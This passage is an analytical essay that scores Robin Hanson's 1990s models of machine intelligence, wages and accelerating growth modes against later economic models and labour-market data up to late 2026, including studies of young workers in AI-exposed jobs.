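| Bottom of the fraction | .48 | .23 | .28 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year | 31% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Wages | Rise 2.8% a year | Halve every two years | Dip, then rise about 30% a year |

The growth rate rises tenfold because both parts of the fraction that determines it change. The numerator becomes five times as large, because the main input to production now gets 35% cheaper every year, whereas before it grew by 1.5%. The denominator falls by about half, because people can now reinvest output in more workers. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, which is faster than output grows, so output per worker falls even though total output grows rapidly.

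The 45% growth rate is sensitive to the model's exponents. When Hanson raised them by a fifth and reduced technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, the doubling time fell from 18 months to less than six, mainly because the denominator shrank to about .08. Doug Bailey, another list member, asked why technology in the model didn't improve faster as the economy grew. Hanson replied that he had left this out so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the result.

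The revised paper includes an example with learning by doing, in which technology improves with experience. If machines take over .009 of labour's .25, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. If they take another .001, steady growth is no longer possible and the economy keeps accelerating. Hanson offered this as a sign that his main estimate was cautious. It also means that the forecast can depend on a difference of .001 in a number that nobody can measure to two decimal places.

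The wage result is more robust because it doesn't depend on the exponents. It requires machines that can do any job, computer prices that keep falling and interest rates that don't rise very fast.

This result is very sensitive to the human-only share, though. Hanson was thinking of services people buy for the status of being served by a real person. If such services always take 5% of output, human wages end up growing with the economy instead of collapsing permanently. He didn't trace the path wages take before then, but his equations imply it. With his numbers, and if people can change jobs freely, wages fall by half over about two years while everyone moves into human-only work. They then grow by about 30% a year and return to their starting level about four and a half years after the fall began.

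### Many kinds of jobs

In the simple model, machines become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson's second, more realistic model ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, people do the rest, and computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper. In this model, every job complements every other.

Wages then follow a simple rule:

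growth of wages = growth of output per person − rate at which the human share of jobs shrinks

In the model, if output per person grows by 2.8% a year and people lose 1% of their remaining jobs each year, wages rise by 1.8% a year. At that rate of job loss, computers would take over 90% of the jobs in about 230 years, and wages would rise the whole time.

By the same rule, wages can fall well before machines do nearly every job if automation is quick. In Hanson's illustration, people are three times as good, relative to computers, at the job three-quarters of the way along the line as at the job a quarter of the way along. With computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing by 22% a year, machines go from 25% of jobs to 75% in only four years. He used this to show how abrupt the change could be, and didn't work out the wages. Output per person rises to 2.25 times its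 starting level while the human share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so wages fall by a quarter even though people still do a quarter of all jobs.

As machines take over nearly all jobs, wages depend on the human advantage in the last few. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it grows without limit as machines approach the last job, and grows quickly enough, wages can keep rising for ever. Hanson had no data on this, and neither does anyone else. He also built a third version of the model that separates hardware from software and raw labour from education, and the results hardly changed.

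In 2008 he explained the many-jobs model again, this time for engineers, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He described a landscape with a rising sea, where the height of the land is the human advantage at each task and machines do the tasks that are under water. Mass-produced cars lowered pay for saddle makers and stable hands but raised it for machinists and designers. So far, he wrote, the gains had outweighed the losses.

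Wages could collapse suddenly if many jobs were just beyond what machines can do, because a small further improvement would let machines do a huge number of them at once. Hanson expected this if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, since a copied person would be about as good as a person at most things. Progress in AI seems to have been less even, with programming well ahead of housework. That makes a sudden collapse in all wages less likely than Hanson's upload scenario would suggest, though programmers' wages could still fall.

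### Wages and income

Hanson forecast a collapse in wages, which many readers took for a forecast of poverty. When Mike Lorrey read the 1998 paper as implying "poverty for all", Hanson replied that he had said no such thing. The model determines wages, but who gets the rest of the income depends on who owns the capital. His results were therefore consistent with humans getting all the consumption, and also with their getting no more per head than the machines.

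In the worked example, a $50,000 wage would fall to about $1,600 after ten years of machine intelligence, while world output would grow about 90-fold. A worker who also started with $1,000 a year from capital, and reinvested enough to keep the same share of the world's capital, would by then receive about $90,000 a year from it.

In 1994 Hanson had promised such people that "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer". He suggested letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, so that everyone would own something before the change came. If voters demanded protection, he thought governments should tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers rather than ban the technology, because a ban would give up the extra wealth. In a footnote he admitted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

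Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, reported on Econlib (2011) that he and Hanson had nearly agreed. Wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans would live well because they would own land, capital and "vast numbers of robots". Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who thought population growth made people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought it kept them poor. A reader called Khoth replied that a robot's subsistence is probably much cheaper than a human's, which is fine for people with capital but dreadful for the majority without it. Another reader, Vladimir, added that land rents would become exorbitant.

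Martin Ford, who writes about automation, made a related complaint in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009). He found Hanson's conclusions "very optimistic" and counterintuitive because they rely on people owning capital. I think this is a valid objection to the policy, but not to the arithmetic.

In the model, humans keep a constant fraction of the world's capital by assumption, but a person who starts with no capital continues to have none.

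### The race between automation and capital

Economists have since built more detailed models of full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task people can. In its model, tasks complement each other more strongly than jobs do in Hanson's, and machines take over the simplest tasks first. As automation advances, the economy has to spread its machines over more tasks, while workers crowd into fewer.

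Automation helps workers at first, provided machines are plentiful. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, twice as many people are available for each task that is left, which eases the labour shortage holding back the economy. In one illustration, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labour. Wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. By the time machines do 91% of tasks, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, because far too many people are competing for the 9% that still require human labour.

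In the long run, wages depend on whether investors can build machines as fast as automation creates uses for them. With the numbers that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, the capital stock can grow by 18% a year, and their formulas give these results:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | Grow 2% a year |
| 9% | Grow 18% a year, the fastest possible |
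| 15% | Grow 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Fall to what a machine earns, and stay there |

The table assumes that some human tasks always remain. If machines can instead do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before year 20. If they can do so after five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investors gradually build enough machines to make labour scarce again. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that Hanson's final collapse had begun.

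Slowing automation can keep wages growing in this model, but it greatly reduces output. In the 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wages would start slowing automation in year 14, and the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income survives near full automation only if AI raises the value of the remaining human work fast enough to offset the loss of tasks that need a human. This condition is close to Hanson's rule for the many-jobs model. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from data. If tasks are strong complements, the economy does more of the work that AI has little data on, which is the work people do. Doing this work supports wages for a while, but it also produces the missing data, and wages stagnate in the long run. If tasks can replace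 each other easily enough, wages grow without limit.

### Why cheaper machines need not lower wages

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found, more surprisingly, that adding machines, or making them all more productive, never lowers the average wage if the economy has *constant returns*, meaning that twice as much capital and labour produces twice as much output. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have exactly the same skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once there are enough tools for everyone. If their skills differ at all, the natives as a group gain from trading with them, although some natives lose.

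Why, then, do wages fall in Hanson's model? Trammell and Korinek, who credit him with inspiring one of theirs, show that capital can move. When robots get cheaper, investors build robots instead of the tools that human workers use. If robots and people are perfect substitutes, then

growth of wages = growth of general technology − (capital's exponent × growth of robot productivity)

If robots improve as fast as Hanson's computer prices fall and capital's exponent is one third, general technology would have to improve by almost 12% a year to keep wages from falling. At Hanson's rate of 1%, wages halve about every six and a half years. Wages therefore still collapse under constant returns, but less than a third as fast as in his model, because interest rates soar instead of holding steady and make machine workers more expensive to finance.

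Hanson's exponents add up to only .77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. This assumption keeps his growth estimate low, as he intended, but it also allows interest rates to stay flat, which makes wages fall faster.

One reason for such diminishing returns is that nobody can make more land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at below 5%. If it stays at 5%, and technology makes only the machines more productive, wages rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. This elasticity measures how readily employers switch from one to the other when relative prices change, and today it is no higher than 1. Above 20, machines would be extremely close substitutes for people, as uploads might well be. If machines are perfect substitutes and technology makes both equally more productive, wages level off. But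 when Korinek and Suh assumed that a fixed resource receives 10% of output, wages peaked after about ten years and then fell, even with the slow automation that otherwise lets them rise forever.

A falling labour share is poor evidence that wages are about to collapse, because wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions before AI becomes a perfect substitute for labour. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages and lowers the labour share over a middle range of elasticities of substitution, and lowers wages only when it is a nearly perfect substitute. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages in the United States while cutting labour's share.

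### Paying people for the computing they save

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumed that computers can do all work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divided work into two types. Growth eventually stops without *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, but can continue without *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work. People can still earn money because their work frees computing power for other uses, and their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

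This resembles Hanson's arbitrage, but in Restrepo's model wages level off because computing eventually makes all the essential goods, so each computation is worth a fixed amount of them. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper compared with other goods. If all work were a bottleneck in Restrepo's economy, even a general improvement in software would not change wages. A worker loses when machines improve faster at her job than at others.

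Restrepo also argued that total wages must end up higher than before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to, assuming constant returns. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from everyone, so their move could not raise total output. They must therefore produce at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone.

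The argument is neat but has two weaknesses. The zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land and energy, as Restrepo acknowledges. He also compares wages with those in an economy with no computing at all, which is a lower standard than today's wages. In addition, the total hides losses for some workers. If software is the limiting factor, a worker's pay drops suddenly when machines learn the last task she can do.

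The models disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they make different assumptions:

| Model | Assumptions | Long-run wages |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines can do every job, computers keep getting cheaper, interest rates are steady | Fall without limit |
| Hanson, variation | The same, but human-only services keep a fixed share of output | Dip, then rise with the economy |
| Korinek and Suh | Some human tasks always remain, and capital keeps up with automation | Rise |
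| Korinek and Suh | Machines do every task, or automation outruns capital | Fall, then level off |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines also automate research | Rise, even after a collapse |
| Trammell and Korinek | Constant returns, machines are imperfect substitutes | Rise |
| Trammell and Korinek | Perfect substitutes, robots improve much faster than other technology | Fall |
| Restrepo | Computers can do all work, only computing and labour are scarce | Level off |

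The level where wages would settle is also uncertain. Trammell and Korinek point out that Korinek and Suh fitted their model to an economy where people still do essential work, and that the same data are consistent with almost any wage after full automation.

### Would people still pay for a human?

The second row of the table depends on a preference for human workers, which economists disagree about. Restrepo doubts that this preference could last given enough computing power. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a machine matched the best in the world, was always available and never got tired, or would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, even work that people still do can't pay more than it would cost to automate.

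Korinek and Suh call the surviving occupations "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. Enough such jobs would keep wages growing. But if AI judges were clearly fairer, human judges might become hard to defend, and a good enough robot priest might pass for a person. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI as work that people may still want a human to do. They note that inflation-adjusted spending on horses and sailboats has risen and fallen since engines replaced them but has not approached zero.

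The comparison with horses offers limited reassurance about wages. In Hanson's variation, wages grow with the economy because human services keep a constant 5% of output, even after output has grown 90-fold. Spending on horses has only held roughly steady. If spending on people did the same, their share of output would shrink towards zero and their wages would stop growing.

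## Wages and employment through 2026

Machines still do only a minority of the world's work. Under that condition, wages rise in proportion to output per worker in Hanson's simplest model and more slowly in his many-jobs model.

Under either model, wages should not have collapsed yet, and a collapse would be easy to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that average hourly earnings in the American private sector were $38.10 in November 2026, up 3.0% from a year earlier before adjusting for inflation. If machines could do every job and wages fell as fast as computer prices, that figure would be about $19 by late 2028.

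### American pay since 1998

| United States | 1998 | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, production and non-supervisory workers | $13.01 | $32.86 (November 2026) | Up about 25% after inflation |
| Median weekly pay, full-time workers | $523 | About $1,200 (2025) | Up about 16% after inflation |
| Output per hour, businesses outside farming | – | – | Up about 75% |
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 4.0% (November 2026) | Down 0.5 points |
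| Share of adults in work | 64.1% | 59.3% (November 2026) | Down 4.8 points |

Production and non-supervisory workers make up about four-fifths of private-sector employees. Their real pay has risen, as Hanson expected, and so has that of the median full-time worker.

Neither wages nor employment has kept up with output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), output per hour grew 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and has grown 2.1% a year since then. It grew faster still between 1998 and 2007. If hourly pay had grown in proportion to output per hour since 1998, production workers would now earn about $46 an hour instead of $32.86.

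Some of this gap comes from measurement. The hourly earnings figure leaves out employers' health insurance and pension contributions. It also excludes most managers, whose pay has grown faster. Statisticians adjust wages for consumer prices, which have risen faster than the prices of what businesses produce. Hanson's model has one kind of worker and one kind of product, so none of these differences can arise in it.

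The labour share avoids most of these problems. It is everything employers pay for labour, including benefits and managers' salaries, divided by the value of output in the same year.

### The falling labour share

In early 2000, workers received 63.9% of the value that American businesses outside farming produced, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED page *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the share falling by another 0.7% in the third quarter. The series leaves out farms and government, so it is not labour's share of GDP, although news reports often call it that.

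Labour's share of output has fallen by a sixth, which counts against the simplest model even though wages haven't collapsed. In that model the wage is αY/L, so labour's share is the constant α. Better technology, more capital or cheaper computers can't change it until machine workers arrive.

The effect on pay follows from an identity:

growth of hourly pay = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour share

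Since 2000, output per hour has grown by about 2% a year while the labour share has shrunk by about 0.7% a year, so hourly pay, including benefits and adjusted for the prices of business output, has grown by about 1.3% a year. If the labour share were still at its early 2000 level, workers would receive 21% more for what they produce today.

Hanson's many-jobs model is consistent with this. In it, labour's share of output shrinks in proportion to the share of jobs that people do. A fall from 63.9% to 52.8% would mean that computers have taken over 17% of the jobs people did in 2000. At the same rate, it would take about 300 years for people to lose 90% of their jobs, and wages would rise throughout if output per hour kept growing as it has.

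But this success is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has measured the human share of jobs independently. Inferring it from the labour share turns Hanson's rule into the identity above, which is true whatever caused the fall. GDN Online, for example, attributes the fall to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs overseas, and more recently to automation and possibly AI. None of Hanson's models includes unions or foreign trade.

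The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the decline. FRED's index implies a labour share of about 56% in 2017, so roughly two thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened by then, five years before ChatGPT was released. Older kinds of automation could still have contributed. Measuring from early 2000 somewhat exaggerates the decline, because that was near the top of the dot-com boom. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin also attributed about a third of the fall up to then to the way statisticians estimate the labour income of the self-employed.

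The past year looks worse for workers. Output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, while the labour share fell 1.6%. Hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of business output, therefore grew only about 0.5%. If the labour share began to fall faster than output per hour rose, average pay would fall, long before machines did most jobs. One year is weak evidence of a new trend, though, because the series is noisy (the share rose slightly at the end of 2025) and government statisticians often revise it.

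### Wages in the rest of the world

Hanson's model describes the world economy, so American wages are only a small part of the record. The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) found that average real wages almost tripled between 1999 and 2017 in the developing and emerging countries of the G20, but rose by only 9% in the advanced ones. The ILO estimates that real wages worldwide fell by 0.9% in 2022, when inflation surged, and grew by 1.8% in 2023 and about 2.7% in 2024.

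Labour's share of world income fell by about 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, a much smaller drop than in the United States. Wages worldwide have therefore stayed fairly close to output, and Hanson's simplest model fits the world better than it fits the United States. But much of the growth in poorer countries came from adopting machines and methods that richer countries already used. That growth fits the forecast, but it is not strong evidence for Hanson's account of how computers affect wages.

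### Jobs, and *The End of Work*

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later because the labour force shrank by a million. The number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). They had added an average of 67,000 a month over the previous twelve months.

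Hiring is weak, but there is little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, whose work tends to suit AI best, was 2.4%, down from 2.9% a year earlier.

Another 1990s forecast fits this record much less well. In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that computers and automation had begun to eliminate jobs in farming, factories and services, and that new industries would employ too few people to make up for the losses. He expected blue-collar workers to nearly disappear by the middle of the 21st century. He thought societies would have to choose between much shorter working hours and mass unemployment, and he wanted governments to support community and voluntary work for people whose labor was no longer needed in the market.

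The number of Americans in work rose from about 125 million in 1995 to 163.6 million in November 2026, while the unemployment rate fell from 5.6% to 4.0%. US factory employees still work 40.5 hours a week, including about three hours of overtime. Worldwide, roughly a billion more people have jobs than in 1995.

Two figures fit Rifkin's forecast. American manufacturing employment has fallen from about 17 million to under 13 million, although imports explain part of the drop and factories have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. The share of American adults in work has also fallen, from 62.9% to 59.3%, mostly because the population has aged. About four in five people aged 25 to 54 had a job in 2025, much as in the late 1990s.

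Rifkin claimed that a decline in employment had already begun, but employment then grew for three decades. His forecast was therefore more than just early, even if the AI of 2026 goes on to do what the software of 1995 could not. Hanson also thought machines would eventually replace most workers, but he did better because his models included a long period in which computers made the remaining human work more valuable.

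### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide losses among small groups. The best-known evidence of such losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

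They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed groups as in the others, there would be 110 young workers in exposed jobs for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

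Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Rates of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, and base pay hardly changed. This fits poorly with Hanson's models, in which everyone who wants work finds it and all the adjustment comes through wages. So far, firms seem to have adjusted mainly through hiring instead. However, the pay data leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter a lot in some of the most exposed jobs.

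The study also bears on Hanson's distinction between complements and substitutes. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these classifications to compare occupations. A one standard deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for the youngest workers. Working through tasks with the model had no clear relation to their employment, but was associated with about 2% higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

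Education is the biggest reason to doubt that AI caused the gap. When the researchers compared occupations with similar proportions of college graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and became only marginally significant. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, and chance could explain the remainder. It's hard to know whether the figures with or without this control are better. Controlling for education helps if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so the control may also remove part of AI's real effect.

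The gap also started changing before ChatGPT was released. Exposed jobs for young workers boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and then declined relative to other jobs. By late 2022, the two groups were back to about their relative position of 2018 and 2019. If the decline were only the end of the boom, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years. In this data, interest rates explain almost none of the decline and remote work explains only a little, although Lambert and Schindler found a larger role for remote work using job adverts and online profiles.

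### Tests with other data

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used two public sources to test for the same pattern, in which young workers lose more ground than older workers in exposed jobs, compared with other jobs. Employers' records up to the end of 2025 showed a relative drop of about 16%. A household survey that runs to September 2026 showed a drop of about 12%, but this shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when they weighted small and large groups of workers equally.

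In their most useful test, they made the same comparison around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, using the industries that are exposed to AI today. The relative drops for young workers were about 15% and 18%. There were no chatbots then, so this pattern can occur without AI, perhaps because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced staff.

In the earlier downturns, exposed industries lost older workers as well as young ones, but since 2022 their employment of older workers has held steady or grown slightly. The United States has also not had a recession since 2022, and the recent drop is larger than the drops in most other periods without a recession. Meng and Chen conclude that exposed jobs have probably become harder for young people to get, but that totals of this kind can't show whether AI is responsible.

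A better test compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

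The average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of only 3% in the first version of the study. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

They found that chatbot users were a little more likely to have changed occupation, and that those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. The switchers were too few to affect the average, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

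Young Danes have also lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed workers, found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their employment of young people any more than other workplaces did. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the firms using it to cut back most. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, though they identified those firms from job adverts rather than by asking workers.

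| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25, more and less exposed jobs | 19% fewer in exposed jobs than if they had kept pace |
| Meng and Chen | US employers' records, to end of 2025 | Young and older workers, exposed and other industries | Relative drop of 16% |
| Meng and Chen | US household survey, to September 2026 | The same, by occupation | Relative drop of 12%, or 2% with different weighting |
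| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and government records, to December 2024 | Chatbot users and non-users | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |

The Danish study has the best design, but its records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could finish much paid work on their own. Its method would also miss any effect that reached all firms equally, for example if employers everywhere delayed hiring because they expected AI to improve. The American payroll data are recent and detailed, but they can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that distinguishes office work from other work.

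AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody can yet measure well by how much. It is hard to explain otherwise why the gap has widened steadily since 2022 and why it is linked to tasks that people hand over entirely to AI. The evidence that AI has lowered wages in general is much weaker.

### Janitors and programmers

In a footnote to his 1994 article, Hanson wrote that "janitorial jobs should be safer longer than programmer jobs". For most of the time since, programming was a much better career. American employers employed about 530,000 computer programmers in 2000 and only about 120,000 in 2024, but many jobs had moved abroad or been given a new title. The number of software developers, whom government statisticians count separately, rose from about 640,000 to 1.7 million. There were a little over two million janitors in both years.

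This doesn't contradict the footnote, which is about the period after machines can do a programmer's job. A fairer test starts in 2022, and it gives Hanson some support. Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* describes the 2025 results from the ADP payrolls, in which employment fell among young software developers but held steady or rose among home health aides. Like janitors, home health aides do physical work that a chatbot can't, so cleaning should be about as safe from language models.

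The match is poor for experienced programmers. In the ADP data, the losses are concentrated among the youngest developers, but their pay still grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while, possibly because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish developers' earnings. Baird and colleagues, cited by Meng and Chen, found that firms adopting Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

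Hanson's reason, the lack of an ordinary body, explains why a janitor is safe from a language model, but it doesn't predict very well which other jobs are exposed. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks generally have to be at their workplace, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues list them among the more exposed. Therapists and lawyers can work through a screen but have relatively low exposure, though Hanson used a lawyer as his example of a worker whom copies would displace.

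He deserves only partial credit because the footnote was about uploads, and any mind without a body would find it harder to sweep a floor than to write code.

### How the wage forecast scores

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998: wages rise while machines do a small share of jobs | Borne out |
| Hanson, 1998, simplest model: wages rise in proportion to output per worker | Refuted for the United States |
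| Hanson, 1998: wages fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs | Condition not met |
| Hanson, 1994: janitors stay safe from uploads for longer than programmers | Condition not met |
| Rifkin, 1995: automation is already shrinking the world's need for workers | Refuted |
| Rifkin, 1995: blue-collar workers all but disappear by mid-century | Date not yet reached |

Hanson deserves only modest credit for forecasting the rise in wages. Wages had been rising for most of two centuries, and nearly every economist in 1998 would have expected that to continue.

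The many-jobs model allows wages to lag behind output, as they have in the United States, but weaker unions and foreign competition could also explain the lag, so the model is still in doubt. To test it, economists would need a count of the tasks machines have taken over that isn't derived from wages or the labour share. They could then check whether pay growth slowed by the amount the model implies. Such a count would be useful soon if AI agents take over office work quickly.

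## Extrapolating the next growth mode from history

Hanson also forecast faster growth without relying on a theory of machines or wages. He fitted a few exponential curves to estimates of world product over two million years and asked what would come next if the pattern continued. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman credits him as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

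Between 1998 and 2000, Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time fell from a year or two to about two weeks. It fell because he changed how he joined the curves together and some of the prehistoric estimates he fitted them to, not because of anything in the world economy.

### Two million years of output

Nobody measured world product before modern times, so economists have to infer it. Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. DeLong called the income figures "largely-Malthusian" in a text reprinted as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). He assumed that people in poor societies turned extra income into more surviving children, so he treated faster population growth as a sign of higher income.

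DeLong (1998) also multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", because about three quarters of modern spending goes to things that did not exist then. He published a second series without this adjustment for readers who disliked it.

Hanson's version has 54 data points and measures output as the number of people it could support at subsistence level. For dates before 10,000 BC, he rejected DeLong's population figures as "forty year old speculations". His May 2000 text instead uses two newer estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

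### Fitting the modes

His first model adds up several exponential terms:

Y(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Y is world product, and each term is a growth mode with its own starting size A and doubling time D. All the modes exist from the beginning, but a fast one starts tiny and overtakes the slower ones much later, as a small savings account with a high interest rate eventually passes a large one with a low rate.

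A sum of four terms fits the data with an average error of 1.8%, and a sum of three fits visibly worse. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious period of history. Hanson labelled it with question marks and suspected that it appeared only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

His second model therefore lets each transition be sharp or gradual. It combines two modes x and y by a rule that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

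C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If the power a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A higher power makes the switch more sudden, and at an infinite power, C equals the larger of the two. If the power is below 1, the modes complement each other and the switch is slow. With three modes and two powers, the model has as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%.

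| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from, sum | Doubling time, CES | Largest from, CES | Speed-up over the mode before, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
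| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times |

The first row shows the growth of the largest animal brains, estimated from fossils, rather than economic growth. Hanson included it as the process that had to come before a human economy could start.

The fitted power is 2.4 for the change to farming and only 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farmers. With a power of 0.094, the growth rate takes about 430 years, roughly from 1800 to 2230, to get from 10% to 90% of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate.

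This is why the industrial mode can have a doubling time of 6.3 years even though the world economy has never grown that fast. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list, questioned the figure when he read a draft in March 2000. Hanson replied that halfway through a transition the economy grows at only half its eventual rate, so the model implied a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century.

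Finney had also asked how the "old" economy could still be larger than the new one until about 2019, given that farmers were such a small part of the American workforce. In the May text, Hanson accepted that farming and industry can't be taken literally here. He tentatively suggested that the new mode might be science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double, and the number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years.

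The model implies that growth should still be speeding up, which people can check without waiting for a new mode. On the fitted curve, world product takes about 13 years to double after 2000, but in Roodman's figures it took 19. DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods would narrow that gap but not close it.

### From past modes to the next one

Hanson assumed that each new mode's speedup over the previous mode comes from one fixed distribution, and that the amount of growth before the next mode takes over comes from another. He could then use the past values to estimate the likely range of future ones.

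In the CES model, the economy currently doubles every 6.3 years. If the next speed-up shortened that time by the same factor as one of the three past speed-ups, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which one is used. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

He could date the next mode by assuming that each mode multiplies world product by a similar factor, compared with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Or he could assume that each mode's own term doubles a similar number of times while it is the largest. Farming's term doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020. If industry's term doubles as many times, at 6.3 years per doubling, it will dominate for 48 years, and the next mode will arrive in 2067.

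| Model and rule | Dates sampled from economic modes | Date sampled from brain growth | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, by growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
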